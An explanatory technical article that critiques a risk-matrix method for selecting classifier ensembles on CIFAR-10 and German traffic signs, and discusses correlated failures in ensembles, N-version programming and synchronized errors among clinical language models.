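| Frequency of the class | Very low error rate | Low error rate | Medium error rate | High error rate | Very high error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| High | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
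| Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low | Low |

The risk table then combines this overall likelihood (rows) with the impact of the error (columns):

| Overall likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
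| High | Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Medium | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

A class pair whose level exceeds the accepted one is a risk concern, and the method then tries to make that error rarer.

For CIFAR-10, Alpizar Santana imagined a self-driving car on an hour-long trip and based the ratings on British road-accident statistics, but stressed that a real application would need ratings from its own experts. Dogs are very common on such a trip. Misclassifying a dog as a cat has a very high impact, because injuring a dog can have legal consequences in the United Kingdom. Thirty ordinary networks misclassified 13.24% of dogs as cats on average, a rate in the very high band. Under the likelihood and risk tables, this error therefore has a very high likelihood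 and a very high risk.

The networks made the reverse error slightly more often, classifying 13.73% of cats as dogs. But its risk level is low because cats have only a medium frequency rating and the error has a very low impact.

The bands have no fixed meaning. Alpizar Santana set them separately for the two collections of images:

| Band | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | below 1% | below 0.2% |
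| Low | 1% to 2.5% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Medium | 2.5% to 4.5% | 0.5% to 1% |
| High | 4.5% to 7.5% | 1% to 1.52% |
| Very high | 7.5% to 20% | 1.52% to 3% |
| Penalty | 20% and above | 3% and above |

An error rate of 2% is low for animals and vehicles but very high for signs, so "high" risks in the two experiments can't be compared. The penalty band overrides both tables and assigns a rating above very high, whatever the impact. It is meant to steer the search for ensembles away from very poor combinations, but it also causes an odd jump in the ratings of minor errors. As the share of cats misclassified as dogs rises towards 20%, the rating of this almost harmless error approaches 1.5, then jumps to at least 5 at 20%, on a scale where very high starts at 4.

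### Why the levels have a fractional part

The program that builds the ensembles tries many combinations of networks and keeps the better ones. With only five levels, a combination that nearly lowered a concern by one level would score the same as one that achieved nothing. Alpizar Santana therefore numbers the levels from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high) and adds a fraction that records how far into its level an error lies. A fall from 4.8 to 4.5 leaves the level unchanged but still counts as an improvement. Ensembles can change only the error rate, so the fraction is based on that rate.

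For dog read as cat, the calculation starts with the position of 13.24% inside the very high band, which runs from 7.5% to 20%:

4 + (0.1324 − 0.075) / (0.2 − 0.075) = 4.46

The next step is the likelihood table. In the row for a very common class, "very high" fills two neighbouring cells, those for high and very high error rates. The value therefore has to climb from 4 to 5 while the error rate crosses two bands, and every step counts half:

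4 + (4.46 − 3) / 2 = 4.73

The 3 is the number of the band where the double cell begins. In the risk table's column for very high impact, each level has a single cell, so the last step leaves the value unchanged: 4 + (4.73 − 4) / 1 = 4.73. The thesis rounds down and gives 4.72.

### Adding up the excesses

Residual risk is the sum, over all risk concerns, of the amount by which each exceeds the accepted level. With that level at 3, the ordinary networks had nine concerns on CIFAR-10:

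| Class pair | Impact | Error rate | Risk | Excess over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog read as cat | Very high | 13.24% | 4.72 | 1.72 |
| Deer read as cat | High | 4.59% | 4.01 | 1.01 |
| Dog read as deer | High | 3.93% | 3.71 | 0.71 |
| Lorry read as car | Very high | 3.91% | 3.70 | 0.70 |
| Deer read as horse | Very high | 3.25% | 3.37 | 0.37 |
| Dog read as bird | High | 2.85% | 3.17 | 0.17 |
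| Dog read as frog | High | 2.73% | 3.11 | 0.11 |
| Bird read as cat | Medium | 4.76% | 3.04 | 0.04 |
| Deer read as frog | Medium | 4.61% | 3.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 4.84 |

These ratings are calculated from the average error rates, so 4.84 isn't the score of any actual network. Alpizar Santana and colleagues report that the 30 networks' residual risks averaged 5.17. This average can be higher than the score calculated from average error rates because a class pair just below 3 on average will be above 3 in some networks, which raises their scores, while being further below 3 in other networks doesn't lower theirs.

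The conference paper calls the accepted level of 3 "medium" and the thesis calls it "high", although the nine class pairs above it are the same. A rating of 3.00 is the bottom of the high range, so the thesis counts a pair as exceeding "high" as soon as it enters that range. If the experts accepted every high risk, only the two pairs above 4 would remain. Lowering the accepted level to 2 gives 21 concerns and a total residual risk of 18.035, of which 9 comes from measuring the original nine pairs from a level one point lower. A percentage cut in residual risk therefore depends on the accepted level, much as a percentage cut in cost depends on the baseline of the cost matrix.

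Safety engineers normally use "residual risk" to mean the risk that remains when they rate a hazard again after adding a safety measure, as Pickering describes in *Risk matrices*. This includes risk they have decided to tolerate, which the York total leaves out. Alpizar Santana points out that when the York total is zero, there may still be misclassifications within the accepted level.

A companion paper, *Risk-aware Real-time Object Detection* (Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson, 2022), applies the method to object detection, where a network must find and label several objects in one picture. Its explicit formula uses a different fraction, so totals from the two versions are not comparable. The fraction measures the error rate against the thresholds of the final risk level, even if the error rate lies in another band. Suppose a very common class has a very-high-impact error at a rate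 of 5.8%, with the CIFAR-10 bands. The tables give a very high risk, but the fraction is slightly negative, so the rating falls below the accepted level of "high" and the pair is left out of the sum.

### What the total leaves out

Alpizar Santana marks some class pairs as irrelevant to the driving scenario and gives them no rating. On CIFAR-10 these are 48 of the 90 possible pairs, covering every confusion between an animal and a vehicle. Adding up the published error rates shows that such confusions account for about 19% of the ordinary networks' mistakes. Sensoy and colleagues' cost matrix for the same ten classes assigned the higher penalties to these errors. Neither choice is unreasonable, since nobody has specified how a car should act on a CIFAR-10 label. Under Alpizar Santana's ratings, however, if a new classifier labelled as lorries all the dogs that the old ones labelled as cats,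 residual risk would fall by 1.72 and accuracy would stay the same.

The distinction between high and very high impact also has no effect on the result, because the two columns of the risk table are identical. On the traffic signs, 34 of the 56 class pairs have a very high impact. Reading a 50 km/h sign as 70 has a high impact and reading it as 120 has a very high one, but at equal error rates both errors get the same risk rating. The method therefore does not prioritize preventing the more harmful error.

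Outside the penalty band, a class that the experts rate as very rarely encountered can never produce more than a low risk. The sign experiment assumes that 70 km/h signs are very rare and 120 km/h signs are very common. The ordinary networks mistook 1.64% of the 70 km/h signs for something other than a speed limit, an error with very high impact, and the risk was rated 1.69. The same error occurred on 1.35% of the 120 km/h signs, and the risk was rated 4.34. Expected cost also gives rare classes less weight, but in proportion to their frequency, so a bad enough outcome can make up for rarity, while no impact in the York tables is high enough to do so.

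### How closely the rating follows the error rate

On held-out images, the ensembles of five and of ten networks both brought dog read as cat down from 4.72 to 4.215, a reduction of 11%. The thesis doesn't give the error rate behind the new rating, but anyone can run its formulas backwards. With a very high impact, the overall likelihood is also 4.215. Undoing the halving gives 3 + 2 × 0.215 = 3.43, which is 43% of the way through the high band, and that band runs from 4.5% to 7.5%:

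0.045 + 0.43 × 0.03 = 0.058

By this calculation, the share of dogs misclassified as cats fell from 13.2% to about 5.8%, but the rating barely changed.

The widths of the bands cause this. For a very common class and a serious error, each percentage point removed between 20% and 7.5% lowers the rating by 0.04, while each point removed between 4.5% and 2.5% lowers it by 0.5. Alpizar Santana acknowledges that bringing an error down from very high takes a large reduction, especially above 10%, and describes choosing the mappings carefully to avoid stretches where the rating hardly changes, because the method can do little there. The largest concern on CIFAR-10 is still in such a stretch. Avoiding these stretches is also a questionable reason for choosing a mapping, because the danger of an error does not depend on how easily an ensemble can reduce it.

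Under the York bands, a smaller proportional cut in errors can score higher if the error rate starts low. Cutting an error rate from 13.2% to 5.8% removes 56% of the mistakes and scores 0.51, while cutting one from 3.9% to 2.4% removes 38% and scores 0.70. One could defend narrower bands at the bottom by arguing that rare errors are harder to remove, or that halving an error rate is worth the same wherever it starts, but the York bands favour low starting rates more than those arguments justify.

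This can reverse the order of two classifiers. Imagine that A and B differ only in how often they read dogs as cats and lorries as cars, both of which have the top ratings for frequency and impact in the thesis. Each classifier sees 1,000 dogs and 1,000 lorries:

| Classifier | Dogs read as cats | Lorries read as cars | Residual risk | Cost at 1 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 39 | 1.92 | 97 |
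| B | 132 | 24 | 1.73 | 156 |

Residual risk favours B because its lorry error falls just below the accepted level. Expected cost favours A, which makes 74 fewer errors on dogs and only 15 more on lorries. B would have the lower expected cost only if an error on a lorry were about five times as bad as an error on a dog. That may well be true, since a driver who misjudges a lorry's length while overtaking can die. But the experts gave both errors the same harm rating, so B's lead on residual risk doesn't come from their assessment of harm.

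The lead also depends on the numbers assigned to the risk levels. The levels have an order but no natural distances between them, so a scale on which "very high" runs from 4 to 7 fits the ratings as well as one on which it runs from 4 to 5. On the longer scale, A has a residual risk of 2.35 and B has a residual risk of 3.18.

### The dispute over risk matrices

Tables like these, usually called risk matrices, are common in engineering and management but often criticized. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that national and international standards had encouraged their use, though little rigorous research had tested whether they improve decisions. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, lists Cox's main criticisms. By Cox's estimate, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating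 to very different risks, rate the smaller of two risks higher, and lead to decisions worse than random ones. Cox also proved that a matrix can rank risks as a quantitative analysis would only if its design follows certain rules. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains this theorem.

The fractional part makes identical ratings rare, but it doesn't prevent reversed ratings, where the smaller risk is rated higher. The thesis's own results contain a likely example. The ordinary networks misclassify 4.59% of deer as cats, which has a high impact and is rated 4.01, and 3.25% of deer as horses, which has a very high impact and is rated 3.37. Both percentages are of deer, so they can be compared directly. The horse error does more expected harm, despite its lower rating, if a very high impact is at least 1.42 times as bad as a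 high one. One step on a five-step scale of harm would normally represent a larger difference than that.

Of the replies to Cox from people who use risk matrices, the most relevant to image classifiers is that experts can often say "high" or "low" where they couldn't defend a cost of 50. This is an advantage, and the York method lets a domain expert take part without learning decision theory. But somebody still has to decide that a high error rate starts at 4.5% and fill in the 50 cells of the two tables. These choices matter as much as the entries of a cost matrix and are harder to question. Alpizar Santana concedes that designing a valid matrix takes considerable expertise, that biased ratings will mislead, and that scales are hard to define unambiguously. A cost comparison sometimes requires less from the expert, who could choose between A and B knowing only the ratio of the two harms.

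Another reply is that the method is established practice. Alpizar Santana chose ISO/IEC 31010 because it expresses an international consensus and lends credibility, and because it offers concrete techniques for rating likelihood and severity. AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components, offers no such techniques. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) answers that an established tool can still have flaws, and gives the example of two fuel leaks that a matrix from an American military standard ranks in the wrong order. ISO/IEC 31010 also gives the matrix less support than the standard's name suggests. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), an identical national edition of the 2019 text, lists the matrix among techniques for recording and reporting, and lists conditional value at risk under a separate heading for techniques that provide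 a measure of risk.

Talbot defends risk matrices as aids to human decisions, useful for provoking discussion and keeping a workshop on track, and attributes most of their flaws to using them alone. He compares studying a matrix apart from its inputs to establishing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't reflect how people take the drug. His defence is reasonable for a meeting of engineers, but it doesn't apply to the York method, in which a program calculates ratings for thousands of candidate ensembles and acts on them with nobody there to object if a number looks wrong. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, recommends spending less time on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more on mapping out possible accidents and checking that the safeguards against them work.

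The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance notes that matrices take safety issues one at a time and so don't help with understanding the overall risk. It advises against using them to check quantitative targets or as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. They can, however, pick out serious issues for closer study. Choosing which class pairs deserve a specialist network is a use of that kind. Adding the ratings into one total for a program to minimise goes well beyond it. Developers could instead minimise expected cost, trying a range of costs where the experts can't agree on one.

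## Why ensemble members must fail on different images

An ensemble can correct an error only if some members are right where others are wrong. Suppose three classifiers each mislabel 10% of images, their failures are independent, and the majority decides the label. The probability that two particular members fail while the third is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. There are three such pairs, and all three members fail with probability 0.001, so the majority vote is wrong on 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8% of images.

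Now suppose all three members fail together on 5% of images, perhaps because the object is tiny or half hidden. Each member's other errors fall among the remaining 95% of images, where its error rate is 5/95, or 5.3%. If failures there are independent, the vote errs on 0.8% of those images. Its total error rate is about 5.8%, twice as high as before, although each member is as accurate as it was. If added members share the same failures, the vote's error rate can't fall below 5%, however many there are. Without shared failures, a majority of 21 independent members with 10% error would be wrong about once in 740,000 images.

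A majority vote can make more errors than any of its members. For example, three members A, B and C might classify 100 images, with A and B both wrong on the first five, A and C on the next five, and B and C on the five after that. Each member makes 10 errors, but the vote makes 15. If no two members are ever wrong on the same image, the vote makes none. Three members with 10% error can therefore produce a vote with an error rate anywhere from 0% to 15%.

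### Disagreement and squared error

For squared error, the benefit of disagreement has an exact formula. Krogh and Vedelsby published it in the mid-1990s as the ambiguity decomposition. If q₁ to qₘ are the members' outputs, q̄ is their average and y is the true value, then

(q̄ − y)² = (1/m) Σᵢ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/m) Σᵢ (qᵢ − q̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's error. The first term on the right is the members' average error, and the second is the ambiguity, which measures how far their outputs spread around the average output. The formula follows from writing each qᵢ − y as (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero.

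Suppose three members give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and there is a pedestrian, so y is 1. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The ensemble predicts their mean, 0.6, so its squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. This is 0.06 lower than the members' average error, and 0.06 is the ambiguity. If there is no pedestrian, the members' average error is 0.42 and the ensemble's is 0.36. The difference is again 0.06, because the ambiguity doesn't depend on the true label.

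Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, point out that people often wrongly cite this result as the reason all ensembles work. It holds for squared error and a plain average. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, they derive a formula of the same form, but it requires combining the members' outputs with a normalised geometric mean. This multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the m-th root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is equivalent to averaging the raw scores.

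The more common practice is to average the probabilities. Wood and colleagues prove that the ensemble's cross-entropy is then still never above the members' average, but the gain depends on the true label. Two members that give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 show the difference. The gain here is the members' average loss minus the ensemble's:

| What the ensemble averages | Combined probability | Gain if there is a pedestrian | Gain if there is none |
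|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.90 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Probabilities | 0.835 | 0.013 | 0.553 |

Averaging probabilities helps most when a member is confidently wrong. It can also change a least-cost decision. The earlier "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.06 average 0.021, which is enough to make the car brake. Averaging the raw scores instead gives 0.005, which is below the braking threshold of 1/101.

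### When diversity hurts

Developers can always make members disagree more by making them worse. Wood and colleagues therefore split an ensemble's expected loss into four parts:

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the loss that even the best possible classifier would have. Bias is the loss from errors in a training method's typical prediction, and variance is the loss from individual training runs scattering around that prediction. Diversity is the expected ambiguity, and it lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same. In one experiment on handwritten digits, an ensemble of networks with 20 hidden neurons was more diverse than one of networks with 100, but the larger networks had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble did better.

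If all members share an architecture and a training method, and the ensemble combines their outputs in the way that matches the loss, diversity can at most cancel the error due to variance, and the error due to bias remains. For example, if nearly every training run produces a network that misreads a muddy stop sign as a speed limit sign, an ensemble of such networks will usually misread it too. Members from different model families can reduce bias, since their typical mistakes may differ.

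A majority vote judged by its error rate has no such simple formula. Wood and colleagues define the effect of diversity on a vote as the members' average error minus the vote's error. This difference can be negative, and in the example with 100 images it is 10% − 15%, or minus five percentage points. They also prove that the effect can't be measured without the true labels. Developers therefore can't tell from disagreement alone whether a vote is helping, and Wood and colleagues conclude that maximising diversity is the wrong aim.

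Voting amplifies whichever answer the training method tends to produce. In Jordan's experiment, 60.7% of the networks trained from different seeds classified one of the two CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 36.2% classified the other correctly. If the networks that are wrong all choose the same label, a vote of three randomly chosen networks is right 65.8% of the time on the first image but only 29.8% on the second.

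### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers relied on independent failures long before deep ensembles. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, which run side by side while a voter picks the majority output. If failures are independent, a few mediocre programs make a very reliable system. Knight and Leveson (1986) noted in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that safety-critical systems already used the idea. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount.

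To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult the same reference books. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that a common set wouldn't filter out shared faults.

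The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet as many as eight programs failed on the same input, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

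Voting still cut the average failure rate from 0.07% of inputs for a single program to 0.004% for groups of three, about one seventeenth as often. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on at most 0.00015% of inputs. Their actual failure rate was roughly 27 times that limit.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual, the programmers were students and there was too little testing. They claimed that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, 82 faults were found before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

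In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that the number of identical faults is irrelevant because a voter compares outputs, and many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from different faults in unrelated parts of the code. They also noted that the UCLA study had not tested independence. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose researchers included one of the critics, did test it and also rejected the independence assumption.

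NASA's figures suggest that the amount of correlation varies between projects. Its programs failed on 0.6% of inputs individually and 0.02% in groups of three. Independence would predict at most about 0.011% for the groups, so the excess was around twofold instead of 27-fold. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their particular problem, and the two experiments together support measuring the correlation in each new system. Measuring it is impractical for extremely reliable systems. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates such systems need.

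The question is relevant again because language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes. Versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than the programs written by 27 students did.

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others. This is enough to correlate failures even if the programmers have no contact, and the same holds for networks trained from separate seeds. Suppose a network has a 4% chance of error on each of 900 easy images and a 64% chance on each of 100 hard ones, for an overall error of 10%. A majority vote of three such networks, trained independently, has an error of 7.5%. It would be 2.8% if each network had a 10% chance of error on every image. Members of a deep ensemble also share their architecture, training images and any wrong labels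 among those images.

### Several networks or one larger one

Deep ensembles became popular through the 2017 conference paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who found that the ensembles gave well-calibrated probabilities. Later studies reported that ensembles were also less overconfident than other methods on unfamiliar images. The usual explanation was that members trained on the same images agree on similar images but disagree on others, which would give an ensemble information that no single network has.

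Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by comparing an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single, wider network of a similar design on CIFAR-10. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, for which the ambiguity decomposition holds exactly. Both classifiers scored about 0.084, and they improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.81, about as high as the researchers would expect from two equally good ensembles.

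The ensemble's members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each member was also less certain by itself. Among images with the same average uncertainty per member, disagreement was nearly identical on familiar and unfamiliar collections. Disagreement on unfamiliar images was therefore less informative than it had seemed, which matters for any classifier that abstains when its members disagree.

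Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles lose less accuracy than single networks on new image collections. For single networks, accuracy on new images rises almost linearly with accuracy on the original test images. They compared ensembles with 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, and the ensembles fell on almost the same line, even when they mixed architectures. Ensembles did better on new images because they were more accurate in general, and a single network with the same accuracy on the original images did about as well.

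These results weaken the case for ensembles as a special safety measure, but not the case for using them. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and they acknowledge that training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reports that, when the memory budget is large enough, splitting one network into several independent ones improves performance. Abe and colleagues also compared averages over all errors, and two classifiers with the same Brier score can differ in how often they read a 30 sign as 130. A developer can change how often an ensemble makes that mistake by weighting or replacing its members.

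*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) provides newer evidence in favour of ensembles on a different task, in which doubtful predictions are referred to a human expert. With ensembles, substantially fewer wrong predictions went unchecked than with a single model, though moderately more predictions were referred. The models classified text and tables, not images. The single model came from the same pool as the ensembles, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger model would have done as well. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that models may agree and all be wrong.

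### Whether harmful errors fall with the rest

The example with easy and hard images shows how total errors can fall while dangerous ones increase. The three networks average 100 errors per 1,000 images, 36 on easy images and 64 on hard ones. Voting reduces the errors on easy images to about 4 but raises those on hard images to 70. If the hard images show pedestrians at night and the easy ones show traffic signs in daylight, voting improves accuracy but causes the car to miss more pedestrians.

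With more than two classes, an ensemble's accuracy also depends on whether its members choose the same wrong label. Suppose 40% of networks label a photograph of a dog correctly. If the other 60% all label it "cat", a large ensemble that picks the most frequent label will choose "cat" almost every time. If they split evenly among six other labels, each gets 10% and "dog" wins. Voting is therefore much better at removing scattered mistakes than a persistent confusion between two classes. Misreading dogs as cats may be such a confusion. It is the largest risk concern in the York work on CIFAR-10, and is much more common than any other single misreading of dogs listed there.

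The least-cost rule changes how many members have to fail before the ensemble does. In the earlier example, a "pedestrian" probability of about 3% from one member was enough to make a three-member ensemble brake, so the ensemble misses a pedestrian only when all three members give very low probabilities. If each does so independently for 10% of pedestrians, the ensemble misses 0.1% of them. But if all three fail together on 5%, it misses slightly more than 5%, about 50 times as many, whereas shared failures only doubled the error of the majority vote. Independence therefore matters much more when one member is enough to prevent a miss than when a majority is required.

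A classifier with a low error rate can also make serious errors. Suppose a missed pedestrian has a loss of 100 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. A classifier that only misses pedestrians, on 0.5% of images, then has the same expected loss per image (0.5) as one that only raises false alarms, on 50% of images. The first is 99.5% accurate, but every error it makes is a missed pedestrian. Salako (2020) proves more generally, in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, that among classifiers with the same expected loss, the most reliable are the most likely to have high-impact failures.

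Salako uses this trade-off by picking one of several different classifiers at random for each new case. The mixture has a balance of failure rate and severity that none of its members offers. He also shows that the combination with the lowest expected loss isn't necessarily the one that fails least often. A developer who reports only expected loss or only failure rate omits information that the people at risk would want to know.

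The gains from an ensemble can also differ between groups of people. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer et al., 2024) found, using photographs of faces and medical images, that ensembles improved performance more for some groups than for others, and that differences in how much the members' predictions differed from one another within each group could explain the effect. In the voting example, suppose members make 10% errors in both groups, but their failures are independent in one and shared on 5% of images in the other. The vote reduces the error rates to 2.8% and 5.8%, creating a gap of three percentage points where there was none. The paper found that adjusting the decision thresholds for each group afterwards was an effective remedy. A similar gap could appear between harmful and harmless class pairs, so an average gain can't replace separate measurements.

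### Three models with the same wrong answer

Few studies measure how often all members make the same mistake and how harmful that mistake is. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did so for 200 radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. The members were language models answering text-only multiple-choice questions, not image classifiers, so the rates don't carry over to photographs. A radiologist marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm or mismanagement.

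Wind and colleagues built four ensembles of three models and counted a synchronized failure when all three models chose the same wrong option. This happened on an average of 5.9% of questions when the models relied on their own knowledge, and 6.5% when they also received passages from a radiology reference site. Without the passages, the 34 models in the study had an average accuracy of 73.5%. Three independent models with that accuracy would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, including those where they chose different wrong options.

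The ensemble of the largest models had the highest rate. With the retrieved passages, its majority vote was wrong on 26 of the 200 questions, and on 18 of those all three models picked the same wrong option. Without the passages, it was wrong on 29 questions, and all three models agreed on 14 of those. The passages therefore improved accuracy but increased the number of errors that couldn't be detected from disagreement among the models. High-risk errors still fell from 15 to 10.

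The ensembles were more accurate than the average of the 34 models and made fewer high-risk errors, but that average is easy to beat because the 34 include some very small models. On average, the ensembles were less accurate than their own best member and made more high-risk errors, so combining three models was not reliably safer than using one good model. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since a hospital would have to identify the best model in advance, and the model that scores highest on 200 questions does so partly by luck.

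The dangerous errors were also concentrated on certain questions. On each of fifteen questions, more than half of the models working without outside information made a high-risk error. All 34 models got the same two questions wrong, so no vote among them could have corrected those answers. Better information helped more than voting. When the models received an explanation written by a clinician, with one distracting sentence added, synchronized failures in the largest-model ensemble fell from 7% to 2% of questions. The clinician knew the correct answers, so this is an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve, but it suggests that correcting errors shared by every member requires changing what the members know or learn.

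## Specialist networks combined by a search over accuracy and risk

The York method trains a group of specialist networks to avoid each serious error and adds them to a pool of ordinary networks. A genetic algorithm then chooses which networks to combine and how much weight to give each one, searching for a high F1 score and a low residual risk (the total amount by which the risk concerns exceed the accepted level).

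### Training the candidates

The method starts with ordinary networks. For CIFAR-10, Alpizar Santana trained 30 convolutional networks with the same design but different random starting weights, each for 100 epochs. Their F1 scores averaged 0.7907. An error that is frequent on average across all 30 networks is more likely to come from the design or the training images than from the starting weights of any one network.

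The average error rates and the experts' ratings then determine the risk concerns. CIFAR-10 has nine concerns if the accepted level is 3 and 21 if it is 2. For each concern, Alpizar Santana trained 30 specialists, ten each with penalty weights of 2, 5 and 10, for a total of 270 specialists for nine concerns and 630 for 21. One ordinary network took about 4.5 hours to train. If specialists take equally long, the 300 networks for the nine-concern experiment would take about 1,356 hours, or eight weeks, on one machine.

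With 21 concerns, the specialists' residual risk averaged 18.04, compared with 17.58 for the ordinary networks, so they were no safer overall, although their average F1 score was slightly higher, at 0.7946. A specialist tends to make the error it specializes in avoiding less often and some other errors more often, so it is useful mainly when combined with networks that have different weaknesses.

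### Two versions of the loss

The York papers print two different losses for the specialists. In the classifier paper, Alpizar Santana and colleagues describe a penalty on a class pair, such as dog read as cat. But the formula they print, which the thesis repeats, is

loss = −Σⱼ ωⱼ yⱼ log pⱼ

averaged over the training images. This is a class weight, which depends only on the true class. If dogs have a weight of 10, every dog image counts ten times, whether the network labels it "cat", "horse" or "dog".

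In the object-detection paper, Alpizar Santana and colleagues print a loss that does depend on the pair. It multiplies the cross-entropy by one of two weights:

- ωN² / (N² + ω − 1) if the true class is "dog" and the most probable class is "cat"
- N² / (N² + ω − 1) in every other case

Here N is the number of classes. The denominator keeps the average weight at 1 over all N² combinations of true and predicted class. With ten classes and ω = 10, the two weights are 9.17 and 0.917. The losses for three images of dogs show the difference:

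| Network's probabilities | Ordinary loss | Weight of 10 on the true class | Weight of 10 on dog read as cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.5, dog 0.4, deer 0.1 | 0.92 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Deer 0.5, dog 0.4, cat 0.1 | 0.92 | 9.2 | 0.84 |
| Dog 0.6, cat 0.4 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.47 |

The class weight makes the network more likely to answer "dog" in general. The pair weight mainly affects dogs that the network currently classifies as cats, and it stops having an effect once "dog" scores slightly higher than "cat".

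The choice of loss also affects how varied the specialists are. Four of the nine CIFAR-10 concerns are misclassified dogs and three are misclassified deer. With the class weight, a specialist meant to avoid reading dogs as cats has the same loss as one meant to avoid reading dogs as frogs, so the nine groups of specialists would have only four different losses. Elsewhere in the thesis, Alpizar Santana contradicts the published formula by writing that the weight applies to each relevant misclassification, so the experiments may have used a pair weight.

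Either loss can reduce one error while substantially increasing another. As the weight against mistaking dogs for cats increased, the networks mistook fewer dogs for cats but more cats for dogs. The ordinary networks recognised about 61% of cats, while the specialists with a weight of 10 recognised only about 47%. A class weight would have this effect because it inflates the probability of the weighted class, as in the pedestrian example. A weight of 10 raises a "dog" probability of 0.1 to about 0.53.

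The York ratings count little of this damage below the 20% penalty band. On the German traffic signs, which the networks classify far more accurately, the side effect was much smaller. Giving a weight of 10 to the error of reading 60 km/h as 80 km/h raised recall for the 60 km/h signs from about 0.96 to 0.98 and lowered it for the 80 km/h signs from about 0.99 to just under 0.97.

### How the genetic search works

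The search considers only some of the networks. For each concern, Alpizar Santana randomly picked eight specialists from the Pareto front, meaning that no other network in their group was better on one goal without being worse on the other. He added eight ordinary networks picked in the same way. Nine concerns give a pool of 80 candidates, and 21 concerns give 176. There are about 1.6 trillion ways to choose ten networks from 80, even before setting any weights.

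A genetic algorithm randomly combines and alters a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Unlike ordinary training, it needs only a score for each candidate, not derivatives, so it suits measures like residual risk, which can jump when an error rate crosses a threshold. Each candidate ensemble is a list of numbers called a chromosome. For every network in the pool, it contains an on/off switch and ten weights between 0 and 1, one for each class. With 80 networks, a chromosome has 80 switches and 800 weights.

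To create new ensembles, the algorithm takes two existing ones, cuts both lists of switches at the same random point and exchanges the parts. This is crossover. The thesis gives an example with a pool of ten networks and a limit of three to five members:

| | Switches for networks 1 to 10 | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 5 |
| Parent B | 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 4 |
| Child 1: first two switches from A, the rest from B | 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 6 |
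| Child 1 after repair | 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 5 |
| Child 2: first two switches from B, the rest from A | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 3 |
| Child 2 after mutation | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 3 |

Child 1 has too many members, so the algorithm turns off one at random, here network 2. Mutation swaps two randomly chosen switches. In Child 2, this replaces network 3 with network 1 and keeps the number of members the same.

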